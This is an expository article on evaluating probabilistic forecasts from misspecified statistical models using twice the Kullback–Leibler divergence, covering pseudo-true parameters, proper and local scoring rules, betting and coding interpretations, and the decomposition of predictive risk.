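# Scoring the Forecasts of Misspecified Models by Twice the Kullback–Leibler Divergence

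## What is being measured when a wrong model makes a forecast?

Twice the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a probability forecast is from the distribution that produces the outcomes. Statisticians use it to grade forecasting models, especially when none of the candidates is exactly right. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler published the underlying idea in 1951, and several standard tools for choosing between models are now based on it. For example, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates twice the KL divergence up to a constant that all the candidate models share.

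### Forecasts, models and the truth

The forecasts in question are probabilistic. *Probabilistic forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuß, 2014) defines a probabilistic forecast as a probability distribution over the future quantity, which statisticians call the predictive distribution. A point forecast gives a single value, such as 2.4 per cent for next year's inflation. The Bank of England's quarterly inflation report gives probabilistic forecasts. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery also point to financial risk management, where analysts forecast the distribution of a portfolio's value.

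The distribution of a quantity that can fall anywhere on a scale usually has a density, a curve that is never negative and has a total area of 1 under it. The probability of an outcome between two values is the area under the curve between them. The height of the curve is therefore not a probability and can exceed 1, but outcomes fall more often where the curve is high.

A parametric model is a family of densities that have the same general form and differ only in a few numbers, called parameters. The density p(y|θ) is the member with parameter value θ. Fitting the model means using past data to choose θ or to assign probabilities to different values of it. The outcomes come from the data-generating density g, which the forecaster does not know. The model is misspecified when no value of θ makes p(y|θ) equal to g.

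In a simple example, outcomes come from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution g with mean 0 and variance 2. The forecaster does not know this and uses a normal model with unknown mean θ and variance fixed at 1. Every distribution in the model is too narrow, whatever its mean. Under g, about 3.4 per cent of outcomes lie more than 3 units from zero, but the model with θ = 0 gives 0.27 per cent. More data can improve the estimate of θ but cannot correct the variance, because the model fixes it.

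Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, use the standard terms "M-closed", for work in which the model family contains the true distribution, and "M-open", for work in which it does not. They note that statisticians increasingly accept that their work is M-open. They prefer to read g as the density that a decision maker would write down after unlimited time and reflection, and caution against imagining that nature literally samples from g, though the mathematics is the same on either reading.

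### The divergence and its direction

The KL divergence from g to a forecast density p is

$$\mathrm{KL}(g,p)=\int g(y)\,\ln\frac{g(y)}{p(y)}\,dy=E_g\!\left[\ln\frac{g(y)}{p(y)}\right],$$

where E_g means the average over outcomes that g produces. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback Leibler information* gives the same definition, with the average under the distribution that stands in the numerator. For each possible outcome, compare the density that g gave it with the density that the forecast gave it, take the logarithm of the ratio, and average.

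In the example with θ = 0, the log ratio is y²/4 − ½ ln 2. At y = 0 it is −0.347, so the narrow forecast has a higher density there than the true distribution g. At y = 3 it is 1.90, so g has nearly seven times the density of the forecast. The forecast has the higher density only for outcomes within about 1.18 of zero. Since y² averages 2 under g, the log ratio averages ½ − ½ ln 2 = 0.153.

Individual log ratios can be negative, then, but their average under g cannot. The proof needs only Jensen's inequality, which for the logarithm means that the average of a log is never larger than the log of the average:

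$$-\mathrm{KL}(g,p)=E_g\!\left[\ln\frac{p(y)}{g(y)}\right]\le\ln E_g\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{g(y)}\right]$$

$$=\ln\int g(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{g(y)}\,dy=\ln\int p(y)\,dy=\ln 1=0.$$

Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) add that the divergence is zero only when the ratio of p to g is constant, which forces p and g to be the same density. The score is therefore zero if and only if the forecast is perfect.

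Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and logarithms to base 2 give it in bits (0.153 nats is 0.221 bits). Since e raised to 0.153 is about 1.17, the true distribution assigns each outcome about 17 per cent more density, on a geometric average, than the best forecast in the family.

The divergence is not symmetric. In the example, averaging over outcomes from the forecast would give 0.097 rather than 0.153. There are two good reasons to average over outcomes from the true distribution g when grading forecasts. The simpler one is that the outcomes that will test the forecast come from g, so an error in any region should count in proportion to how often g produces outcomes there.

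The choice of which distribution to average under can matter a lot when the truth has two humps. Suppose that half of all outcomes come from a normal distribution with mean −3 and variance 1, half come from one with mean 3 and variance 1, and the forecaster must state a single normal distribution. Averaging under the truth favours a normal with mean 0 and variance 10, which covers both humps but fits neither well, and has a divergence of about 0.46 nats. Averaging under the forecast favours a narrow normal on one hump, because that forecast puts little of its mass where the truth has little. But half of the outcomes would fall on the other hump, so the narrow forecast has a divergence of about 8.3 nats when the average is taken under the truth.

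The practical reason comes from splitting the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{KL}(g,p)=E_g[\ln g(y)]-E_g[\ln p(y)].$$

The term E_g[ln g(y)] is unknown but the same for every forecast, so the difference between two forecasts in KL divergence equals the difference in their average log density under g, with the sign reversed. The forecaster can compute a forecast's log density, and past data are a sample from g, so an average over the data can approximate the average under g. The reversed divergence lacks this advantage, because the forecaster would need the value of ln g at points where the forecast puts its mass.

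Because the KL divergence averages under the truth g, a forecast that gives zero density to a region where g has some probability gets an infinite divergence. Jewson and colleagues stress that the divergence puts a large weight on getting the tails right, sometimes making the fit worse in the centre. Statisticians don't always average under the truth. *Testing for Endogeneity* (2026), on a Bayesian method for economic models, averages under the candidate distribution to find the one nearest the truth for each parameter value, then averages under the truth to define the best parameter value.

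### The best member of a wrong family

When the model is misspecified there is no true value of θ to look for. Its place goes to the pseudo-true parameter θ*, the value whose density is closest to g. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Misspecified Models with Big Data*, write it in two equivalent ways:

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta \mathrm{KL}\left[g(y),p(y\mid\theta)\right]=\arg\max_\theta E_g\left[\ln p(y\mid\theta)\right].$$

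The equivalence follows from the split above, since E_g[ln g(y)] does not involve θ.

There may be ties. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) accordingly defines a pseudo-true parameter as any minimiser, and De Blasi and Walker (2012), in *Bayesian asymptotics with misspecified models*, work with a whole set of pseudo-true densities. If the forecaster in the example could choose only θ = −1 or θ = 1, the two would be equally close to g. With θ free to take any value there is no tie. Under g the average of (y − θ)² is 2 + θ², and putting this into the definition gives

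$$2\,\mathrm{KL}\left[g(y),p(y\mid\theta)\right]=1-\ln 2+\theta^2.$$

The minimum is 1 − ln 2 = 0.307, at θ* = 0. No forecast that consists of a single member of the family can have a lower value, however much data the forecaster collects.

*Mind the second gap* (2026), a paper on interrupted measurement records, gives a formula for checking the arithmetic. For Gaussian models with a fixed mean, twice the KL divergence equals, up to a constant, the log determinant of the model's covariance matrix plus the trace of the product of its inverse and the true covariance. With one variable, a model variance of 1 and a true variance of 2, the formula gives ln 1 + 2/1 = 2 for the model and ln 2 + 2/2 = 1.693 for the truth. The difference is again 0.307.

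That floor comes entirely from the spread. The true mean and θ* are both 0, so a forecaster who finds θ* has the centre right, and a grader who looked only at point forecasts would find nothing to improve. More generally, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) show in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that a normal model with fixed variance has its lowest average log loss at the parameter value that minimises average squared error. Freeing the variance would remove the floor here, because the data are normal and the wider family would contain g. For any g, the closest normal density has the same mean and variance as g. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) uses this fact to explain what a normal model estimates when the data are not normal.

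Whether θ* is worth knowing in itself depends on the problem. The fitting procedure aims at θ*, but *The Statistical Compass* warns that this can be dangerous if the scientist wanted a different quantity. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) makes a similar point about contaminated data, where a few outliers can shift the KL-closest member of the model family to an unhelpful value. This matters less for forecasting, which requires a good density for the next outcome but not an interpretable parameter, though outliers distort the forecast too.

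### From the best member to an actual forecast

Forecasters don't know g, so they can't compute θ* and must estimate it from data. The most common method is maximum likelihood, which picks the value of θ that gives the observed data the highest density. As the sample grows, its average log density approaches E_g[ln p(y|θ)], which θ* maximises, so the estimate converges to θ*. The Stanford notes present this argument as a heuristic and cite Halbert White's article on misspecified models (*Econometrica*, Volume 50, Issue 1, January 1982) for the exact conditions.

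The plug-in predictive is the model with the estimate in place of θ. In the example, the estimate is the sample mean. If ten observations average 0.4, the plug-in predictive is normal with mean 0.4 and variance 1, and twice its divergence from g is 0.307 + 0.16 = 0.467. The 0.16 comes from having only ten observations and shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, but the 0.307 remains.

A Bayesian forecaster starts instead with a prior, a probability distribution over θ that expresses belief before the data, and updates it to a posterior. The posterior predictive is the average of the model's densities, each weighted by the posterior:

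$$p(\tilde y\mid y)=\int p(\tilde y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta,$$

where y is now the data in hand and ỹ the future outcome. With a flat prior, which favours no value of θ, the same ten observations give a normal distribution with mean 0.4 and variance 1.1. The extra 0.1 reflects uncertainty about θ. It also takes the forecast outside the model, since every member has variance exactly 1, and so the floor of 0.307 does not bind it. *Duality and Error for Predictively Oriented Inference* (2026) gives an example in which a mixture of models beats every one of its components.

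In the example, the posterior narrows around the sample mean, and the posterior predictive approaches the density at θ* as data accumulate. De Blasi and Walker prove that the posterior gathers around the pseudo-true densities, but they assume stronger conditions on the prior than a correct model requires. Textbook accounts often treat this behavior as general.

Grünwald and van Ommen show in simulations how Bayesian inference can go wrong when the model is misspecified. In one simulation, a fair coin decides each data point. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1 and y is noise around zero; on tails, both are exactly zero. The models are polynomial regressions that assume the same noise everywhere, and the one closest to the true distribution is a flat line at zero. Yet as the sample grew, the posterior moved most of its weight to increasingly complicated polynomials, and it predicted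 poorly by squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen present this as an illustration of what can happen in principle, and leave open how often real data behave this way.

### The measure in one formula

Li and colleagues describe twice the KL divergence from g to the predictive distribution as a common way to quantify how well a misspecified model predicts. Averaged over the data sets that g could have produced, it becomes

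$$\text{Risk}=E_{y}\left[\,2\,E_{\tilde y}\left[\ln\frac{g(\tilde y)}{p(\tilde y\mid y)}\right]\right].$$

The inner average is over future outcomes and the outer one is over the data used for fitting, with both outcomes and data drawn from g. In the example, ỹ is a single outcome. If it stands for several independent outcomes, the divergences of a plug-in forecast add up, so the floor for ten outcomes is 3.07.

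The definition of the divergence does not by itself justify scoring forecasts with this formula. The logarithm needs a defence because forecasts can be scored in other ways. The usual defence starts from the log score, which is minus the log of the density that the forecast gave to what happened. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains that the divergence associated with this score is the KL divergence. The outer average over data sets also needs a reason, since a forecaster has only one data set and might care only about the forecast it produced. The factor of two does not change how models rank, so any case for it has to rest on the scale it gives to the numbers.

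## Why does the log score lead to the KL divergence?

A scoring rule assigns a number S(p, y) to the forecast p when the outcome is y, with lower scores better. The log score is −ln p(y). If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6, the log score is −ln 0.6 = 0.511 if it rains and −ln 0.4 = 0.916 if it stays dry. The main alternative for events like this is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, coded 1 for what happened and 0 for what did not. The same forecast gets a Brier score of 0.32 if it rains and 0.72 if it stays dry. Both scores are widely used. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the public forecasting tournament Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its competitor Metaculus uses the log score.

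*Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) calls a score proper if its average under the true distribution is lowest when the forecast is that distribution, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. Some natural-looking scores are not proper. Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.7 and the score is minus the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of q then has an average score of −(0.3 + 0.4q), which is lowest at q = 1, so a forecaster who knows the probability is 0.7 gets the best average score by forecasting rain with certainty.

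Proper scores are usually meant to encourage honest forecasts, but prizes can undo that incentive. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes a football prediction tournament at the University of York in which the leader, with a few games left, swapped the calculated probabilities for more cautious ones to protect the lead. Fitted models have no such incentives, but properness still matters for grading them because under an improper score a wrong model can score better than the true distribution.

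### The gap to a perfect forecast

Rearranging the earlier split of the KL divergence gives the average log score of a forecast p:

$$E_g[-\ln p(y)]=E_g[-\ln g(y)]+\mathrm{KL}(g,p).$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of g, which is the average log score of a forecaster who knows g. So the KL divergence is the part of the average score that a better forecast could remove. Since it is never negative and is zero only when p equals g, the log score is strictly proper.

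For rain with a true probability of 0.7 and a forecast of 0.6, the average log score is

$$-0.7\ln 0.6-0.3\ln 0.4=0.632.$$

The entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.611, and the average log score exceeds it by 0.0216, which is the KL divergence. A forecast of 0.8 is as far from 0.7 as 0.6 is, but its divergence is 0.0282 because it gives too little probability to the less likely outcome. In the running example with θ = 0, the average log score is 1.919 and the entropy is 1.766, so the gap is again 0.153.

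The derivation doesn't assume any relation between g and the model, so Jewson and colleagues apply it to misspecified models, where the KL divergence is the expected extra loss from quoting the model's density when the data come from g. *Scoring Alternative Forecast Distributions* (Lad and Sanfilippo, 2018) traces the identity to papers by Leonard Savage in 1971 and by James Matheson and Robert Winkler in 1976. I. J. Good had proposed the log score in *Rational Decisions* in 1952 as a way to encourage accurate probability estimates.

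### Every proper score has a divergence

The same subtraction works for any proper score. The average score of the forecast under g, minus the average score of g itself, is a divergence that can't be negative. Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014) note in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference* that for the Brier score this divergence is the sum of squared differences between the true and the forecast probabilities. With a true probability of 0.7, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 both have a Brier divergence of 0.02.

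*Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (Krüger, Lerch and colleagues, 2019) lists three common scores for density forecasts and their divergences. In the table, F is a cumulative distribution function (the probability of an outcome at or below z), m and v are the forecast's mean and variance, and m_g and v_g are the mean and variance of g. The last column gives the divergence in the running example.

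| Score | Value when y happens | Divergence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −ln p(y) | ∫ g(z) ln[g(z)/p(z)] dz | 0.153 |
| Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) | ∫ (F_p(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz | ∫ (F_p(z) − F_g(z))² dz | 0.020 |
| Dawid–Sebastiani | ln v + (y − m)²/v | v_g/v − ln(v_g/v) + (m_g − m)²/v − 1 | 0.307 |

The values aren't comparable between rows, since each score has its own scale. The last value is twice the first because the Dawid–Sebastiani score is, up to a constant, twice the log score of a normal density. The Dawid–Sebastiani score is proper but not strictly proper, because any forecast with the right mean and variance has a divergence of zero, whatever its shape.

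There are infinitely many proper scores. Nine of the ten sections of Savage's 1971 paper cover the mathematics of eliciting a person's probabilities, including how to formulate and characterise scoring rules. Sono (2006) discusses that paper in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, used convex analysis to generalise an earlier characterisation by John McCarthy.

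MacKay explains Savage's construction with a picture for a yes-or-no event. Any smooth convex curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 will do, with its tangent drawn at the forecast q. The forecaster's score is the height of the tangent at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is π, the average score is the height of the tangent at π. A convex curve lies above its tangents, so the average score can't exceed the height of the curve at π, and it equals that height when q = π. The gap between the curve and the tangent at π is the divergence. The curve q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) gives the log score and the KL divergence, while q² − q gives the Brier score (halved).

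Parry and colleagues point out that almost any decision problem also gives a proper score, which is the loss that results when the forecaster acts on the forecast. Suppose that carrying an umbrella means a loss of 1 and getting wet means a loss of 4. Carrying it is then worthwhile if the probability of rain is above 0.25. Forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 all lead to the same action, so they all have a divergence of zero under this score. For someone who faces only this decision, the difference measured by the KL divergence of 0.0216 has no consequences.

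Properness therefore doesn't single out KL, but it does rule out some distances. Krüger and colleagues cite a proof that the Wasserstein distance, a popular measure from optimal transport theory, is not the divergence of any proper score.

### Scoring only what happened

In MacKay's football example, one forecaster gives Brazil a 50 per cent chance of a win, 30 per cent of a draw and 20 per cent of a loss. Another gives 55, 45 and 0. Brazil wins. The Brier score is 0.38 for the first forecaster and 0.405 for the second, so the first scores better despite giving less probability to the actual result, only because of how the two divided the remaining probability. Under the log score, the second forecaster scores better.

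A score is local if it depends on the forecast only through the probability, or density, that the forecast gave to what happened. The log score is local, and with three or more possible outcomes it is essentially the only proper score that is.

The proof for three outcomes is short. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, credits the result to Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill, who published it in 1966. Let the true probabilities be g₁, g₂ and g₃, and let s(x) be the score when the forecast gave probability x to what happened. The average score of a forecast (p₁, p₂, p₃) is

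$$g_1s(p_1)+g_2s(p_2)+g_3s(1-p_1-p_2).$$

If the score is proper, this is lowest when the forecast equals the truth. At that point, moving a little probability from outcome 3 to outcome 1 can't change the average to first order, which means that g₁s′(g₁) = g₃s′(g₃). The same move between outcomes 3 and 2 gives g₂s′(g₂) = g₃s′(g₃). So x s′(x) has the same value at all three probabilities. This has to hold for every possible truth, so x s′(x) is a constant, say −A, and

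$$s(x)=-A\ln x+B.$$

With only two outcomes, the argument yields a single condition, g s′(g) = (1 − g) s′(1 − g), which many functions satisfy. The squared error (1 − x)² does, for example, since both sides equal −2g(1 − g). Every score for a yes-or-no event is local, because the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other. We therefore need the football match rather than the rain example to see why the log score is special.

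Bernardo (1979), *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, is the usual citation for the theorem, although the paper is about the design of experiments, not forecast evaluation. Bernardo starts from the premise that scientists rarely have a clear idea of the utility of their results, so they can't choose the experiment with the highest expected utility in the ordinary way. Bernardo instead treats the scientist's decision as the choice of a probability distribution to report. A later essay with the same title states that if the utility is strictly proper, local and sufficiently smooth, it must have the form A ln q(θ) + B(θ), where q is the reported density and θ the true value. It follows that the best experiment is the one with the largest expected reduction in entropy.

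The term B can vary with the outcome, but it is the same for every forecast, so it cancels in the divergence. The theorem doesn't fix the positive multiplier A, so it gives the KL divergence only up to a positive factor and cannot by itself explain the factor of two.

The theorem's smoothness condition matters little when there are finitely many outcomes, because McCutcheon proves that a strictly decreasing local score that is strictly proper for three or more outcomes must be differentiable. The condition on the range of possible truths matters more. For densities, the derivation by Parry and colleagues assumes a class rich enough to contain densities with any chosen values at any two points. In a narrow class, other local scores can also be proper. If the truth and the forecasts were all normal with variance 1, for instance, every bounded decreasing function of the density at the outcome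 would give a proper score, because each of these scores is best on average for the forecast centred on the true mean. People who work with misspecified models can hardly assume that the truth belongs to so narrow a class, so the theorem applies to them.

Relaxing locality a little lets in more scores. Parry and colleagues allow the score to depend also on the slope of the forecast density at the outcome, and on higher derivatives. They find new proper scores whenever the highest derivative is of even order, and none when it is odd. The simplest one, which Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2005, is

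$$S(p,y)=\frac{p''(y)}{p(y)}-\frac12\left\{\frac{p'(y)}{p(y)}\right\}^2.$$

The Hyvärinen score's divergence is half the average squared difference between the slopes of ln g and ln p, which is 0.25 in the running example. Multiplying p by a constant leaves the score unchanged, so a forecaster can compute it without knowing the factor that makes the density's total area 1. This is an advantage over the log score in models where that factor is hard to calculate. Parry and colleagues give the example of a normal variable that enters the data with a probability that depends on its value. Maximum likelihood typically gives no explicit formula for the estimate there, but the Hyvärinen score does.

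McCutcheon uses a coin and a die to argue that a score should be local. Someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and, only if it lands tails, rolls a die, also of unknown bias. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. Amy gives 0.1 to tails followed by a six and 0.2 to tails followed by another number, while Beatrice gives 0.15 to each. The coin lands heads. Amy's Brier score is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135, so Beatrice scores better only because of the probabilities she gave to rolls of the die, which was never rolled.

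Lad and Sanfilippo take the opposite view, that the log score is incomplete because it leaves out the probability p that the forecast gave to each outcome that did not happen. Their alternative, the total log score, adds −ln(1 − p) for each of these outcomes. It is also proper and favours Beatrice, by 0.682 to 0.685.

I find McCutcheon's example persuasive when the outcomes are mere labels, but less so when they lie on a scale. If a river crests at 2.1 metres, a forecast concentrated near 2 metres seems better than one concentrated near 5, even if both give the same density to 2.1. The CRPS accounts for this difference in distance, but the log score rates the two forecasts equally. Krüger and colleagues conclude that the choice between locality and sensitivity to distance is subjective. I think they are right, because the theorem settles the choice only for someone who already wants locality.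 The two kinds of score can also rank misspecified models differently.

### Adding up and changing scale

The probability of two events both happening is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so the log score of a sequence is the sum of the log scores of its steps. For example, a model that predicts inflation one quarter at a time gets the same total whether the grader scores each quarter separately or the whole path at once.

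Other scores lack this property, and McCutcheon shows that the discrepancy can change which forecaster scores better. In his example, one forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in both New York and Tokyo, and another gives 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. Both treat the two cities as independent, and it rains in both. Adding up the squared errors city by city gives 0.50 for the first forecaster and 0.48 for the second. Scoring the four joint outcomes as a single forecast gives 0.75 and 0.84, which reverses the order. The log score is 1.386 for the first forecaster and 1.322 for the second with both methods.

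The joint calculation also quickly becomes impractical. A knockout tournament with 64 competitors has 63 matches and 2⁶³ possible results, about nine quintillion. The Brier score for the whole tournament requires a probability for every possible result, while the log score requires only the 63 probabilities the forecaster gave to the actual winners.

Additivity also bears on an objection from the economist Reinhard Selten. He argued in 1998 that a score should be neutral, meaning that if one of two theories is right, the penalty for believing the wrong one should be the same whichever is right. The KL divergence is not neutral. In the running example, it is 0.153 in one direction and 0.097 in the other. Selten proved that neutrality and three other axioms lead to the Brier score.

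McCutcheon's reply uses two independent events. One forecaster gives probability 1/2 to an event whose true probability is 1/4, and another gives 1/4 to an event whose true probability is 1/2. Both have a Brier divergence of 0.125. If each forecaster also gives the correct probability for the other event and we score the joint forecasts, the Brier divergences become 0.0625 and 0.078, so correct information about an unrelated event has broken the tie. The KL divergences stay at 0.131 and 0.144 because they add across independent events, and a correct forecast adds zero. Anyone who wants symmetry has to give up additivity, and additivity seems more useful for forecasts of many outcomes.

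A change of variable is a simpler matter. When a forecaster switches from one scale to another, say from prices to log prices, the density at each point gets multiplied by a factor that depends only on the transformation. Bernardo (1998), in *Bayesian Reference Analysis*, gives the standard formula:

$$p_\psi(\psi)=p_\theta\!\left(h^{-1}(\psi)\right)\left|\frac{d h^{-1}(\psi)}{d\psi}\right|,\qquad \psi=h(\theta).$$

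Changing the units of the outcome multiplies g and p by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio g/p, so the KL divergence stays the same but the log score changes. If we record the outcomes in the running example in units ten times as large, every density becomes ten times as high, the average log score falls from 1.919 to −0.384, and the entropy falls from 1.766 to −0.537. The gap between them, which is the KL divergence, is still 0.153. A negative log score therefore does not indicate a problem, and a log score means little without the units.

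The CRPS divergence, by contrast, has the units of the outcome and would fall from 0.020 to 0.002. A nonlinear transformation also changes how much weight it gives to different parts of the scale. For example, moving from log prices to prices stretches the upper end, so differences between the two distributions count for more there.

Invariance alone doesn't single out KL either. The squared Hellinger distance, 1 − ∫√(g(y)p(y)) dy, which Jewson and colleagues discuss as a more robust alternative, is also unchanged by a smooth change of variable. But it is not the divergence of any proper score, because it depends on the square root of g, so the difference between two forecasts' distances from g can't be written as a difference in average score over outcomes from g. Statisticians who minimise it therefore have to estimate g from the data first, whereas with the log score they can average over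 the data directly.

### Bets and codes

Suppose that a bookmaker offers odds that would be fair if the probability of rain were 0.6. A unit staked on rain returns 1/0.6 = 1.67, and a unit staked on dry weather returns 1/0.4 = 2.5. A bettor who knows that the true probability is 0.7 puts 70 per cent of the bank on rain and 30 per cent on dry weather. The bank then grows by a factor of 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 if it rains and shrinks by a factor of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 if it doesn't. The average log of the factor is

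$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.6}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.4}=0.0216,$$

which is the KL divergence from the truth to the bookmaker's forecast. After 100 such bets the bank typically stands at about 8.7 times its starting value. MacKay describes this strategy as Kelly betting, after John Kelly of Bell Labs, who rediscovered in the 1950s an idea that goes back to Bernoulli.

In general, the log of the bank's growth factor on each bet is the bookmaker's log score minus the bettor's. A bettor who believes that the probability is 0.8 and bets accordingly loses money in the long run, with the log of the bank falling by an average of 0.0282 − 0.0216 = 0.0066 per bet. This happens even though the bettor is right that the bookmaker has underrated rain, and even though the two forecasts have the same expected Brier score, since they are equally far from 0.7. MacKay warns that Kelly betting is risky because of such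 losses, and that many bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount.

The betting interpretation applies to someone who reinvests their whole bankroll at every step. If someone instead stakes the same small sum each time, their average profit depends on which bets they accept, and the KL divergence doesn't measure it.

The log score can be interpreted as a code length. McCutcheon introduces this idea with a guessing game in which finding a number between 1 and 1,024 takes ten yes-or-no questions, because each good question halves the possibilities and 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A forecast that spreads its probability evenly gives the right number a probability of 1/1,024, so its log score to base 2 is 10 bits. More generally, a code designed around a forecast p needs about −log₂ p(y) bits to record the outcome y, so outcomes that the forecast made likely get short codes. When the data come from g,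 the KL divergence in bits is the average number of extra bits needed because the code was designed around p instead of g.

Encoding a record of 1,000 independent days, each with a 0.7 chance of rain, takes about 881 bits on average with the best code and about 912 with a code built on a forecast of 0.6. The difference of 31 bits is 1,000 times the KL divergence of 0.0216 nats, converted to bits. Selten complained that the log score is too harsh on forecasts that give tiny probabilities to what then happens. The penalty looks milder in bits, since an outcome with a forecast probability of one in a trillion takes only about 40 bits to encode. An outcome with a forecast probability of zero has no code, and its log score is infinite.

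## How does the divergence become a loss and a risk?

The KL divergence scores a single forecast, but choosing a model requires a score for the model, which gives a different forecast for each data set it might be fitted to. Statistical decision theory has a standard way to get a model's score from the scores of its forecasts. It assigns a loss to each possible action in each state of the world, then averages that loss over the data the decision maker might have seen.

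### The decision problem

The state of the world is the data-generating density g. In the simplest version of the problem, the action is to pick one model from a list. *Deviance Information Criterion for Bayesian model selection* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) uses this version and turns every model into a forecast by the plug-in method. In *Risk of Predictive Distributions and Bayesian Model Comparison of Misspecified Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues), the action is a pair (M, d), where M is a model and d is a way of getting a forecast from it. The paper allows three ways, so five models give fifteen actions. The three are a plug-in predictive that uses the posterior mean, the posterior predictive, and a posterior predictive based on a modified posterior whose spread accounts for misspecification.

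The loss of an action, for one data set y, is twice the KL divergence from g to the forecast that the action produces. The risk is the average given earlier, now with a value for each pair:

$$\text{Risk}(M,d)=E_y\left[2\,\mathrm{KL}\left[g(\tilde y),\,p(\tilde y\mid y,M,d)\right]\right].$$

The best action is the pair with the lowest risk. Li, Wu and colleagues credit this use of risk to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good and a 1975 paper by Aitchison.

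The loss depends on the data because the forecast does. In the running example, a plug-in forecast has a loss of 0.307 + ȳ², where ȳ is the sample mean, so the loss is 0.467 if ȳ = 0.4 and 1.307 if ȳ = 1. The risk is the average loss over repeated samples from g. Across these samples, ȳ has mean 0 and variance 2/n, so ȳ² averages 2/n and the risk is 0.307 + 2/n. With ten observations, the risk is 0.507 regardless of their values.

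### Replicate data and the term that drops out

A fair score requires outcomes that weren't used to fit the model. In the running example with n = 10, the average squared distance from the sample mean is 1.8 for the observations themselves but 2.2 for a new outcome. Scoring the model on the observations understates its error because the sample mean is the point that minimizes their average squared distance.

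In theory, replicate data solve this. They are an imagined second sample, y_rep, of the same size n, drawn from g independently of the first. Using the same size makes the result comparable to the log likelihood of the actual data, which is also a sum over n outcomes. When the outcomes are independent, the risk for n replicates is n times the risk for one, or 5.07 in the example.

The replicate sample doesn't always match the data a forecaster wants to predict. In Li, Wu and colleagues' regression example, the replicates have the same explanatory variables as the original data, so the risk covers new outcomes only at the original values of those variables. For a time series, an independent replicate is a second history of the same length. A real forecast of next quarter's inflation starts from this quarter's, and the recent past can help more or less there than it does in predicting the replicate.

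Splitting the logarithm, as before, gives

$$\text{Risk}(M,d)=E_{y_{rep}}\left[2\ln g(y_{rep})\right]+E_yE_{y_{rep}}\left[-2\ln p(y_{rep}\mid y,M,d)\right].$$

The first term contains only g, so it is again the same for every candidate, and a forecaster who wants only a ranking can drop it. For one new outcome in the example, the first term is −3.531 and the second is 4.038, so the risk is 0.507. A rival forecast with a second term of 4.238 has a risk 0.2 higher, which we can calculate from the second terms alone.

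Dropping the term means that zero no longer indicates a perfect forecast. A value of 4.038 could come from a near-perfect forecast of very noisy outcomes or a poor forecast of predictable ones. All the candidates must also forecast the same outcomes in the same units, because the log score depends on the units.

The constant also disappears only if the average is taken under g. Li, Mallick and colleagues found a problem of this kind in the original argument for the deviance information criterion (DIC), a popular Bayesian tool for comparing models that David Spiegelhalter and colleagues proposed in 2002. The loss implied by that argument averages the replicate data under the candidate model's own density, so the first term changes from model to model and can't be dropped. In their 2025 justification of DIC, Li, Mallick and colleagues average under g instead.

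### The cost of the wrong family and the cost of estimation

The risk of a plug-in forecast has a simple approximate form when the forecast is for one new observation and uses the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ from n independent past ones. To derive it, we expand the loss around the pseudo-true value θ*, work out how far θ̂ typically falls from θ*, and average.

The expansion is

$$2\,\mathrm{KL}\left[g,p(\cdot\mid\hat\theta)\right]\approx 2\,\mathrm{KL}\left[g,p(\cdot\mid\theta^*)\right]+(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}H(\hat\theta-\theta^*).$$

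The first-order term is zero because the divergence has zero slope at its minimum, θ*. The second-order term contains the curvature matrix H because θ enters the divergence only through −E_g[ln p(y|θ)], whose second derivative at θ* is H by definition. The 2 in the loss cancels the ½ in Taylor's formula.

The next step is the distance between θ̂ and θ*. The estimate is the point where the slope of the log likelihood is zero. Let s̄ be the average, over the data, of the first derivative of ln p(y|θ) at θ*. Expanding the slope around θ* gives 0 ≈ s̄ − H(θ̂ − θ*), so

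$$\hat\theta-\theta^*\approx H^{-1}\bar s.$$

Each term in s̄ has mean zero under g, because θ* maximises the average log density, and has variance J. The variance of s̄ is therefore J/n, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{H^{-1}JH^{-1}}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, with J as the filling. To finish, the average of the squared term in the expansion is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of H times this covariance. One H cancels, which leaves

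$$\text{Risk}\approx 2\,\mathrm{KL}\left[g,p(\cdot\mid\theta^*)\right]+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(JH^{-1})}{n}.$$

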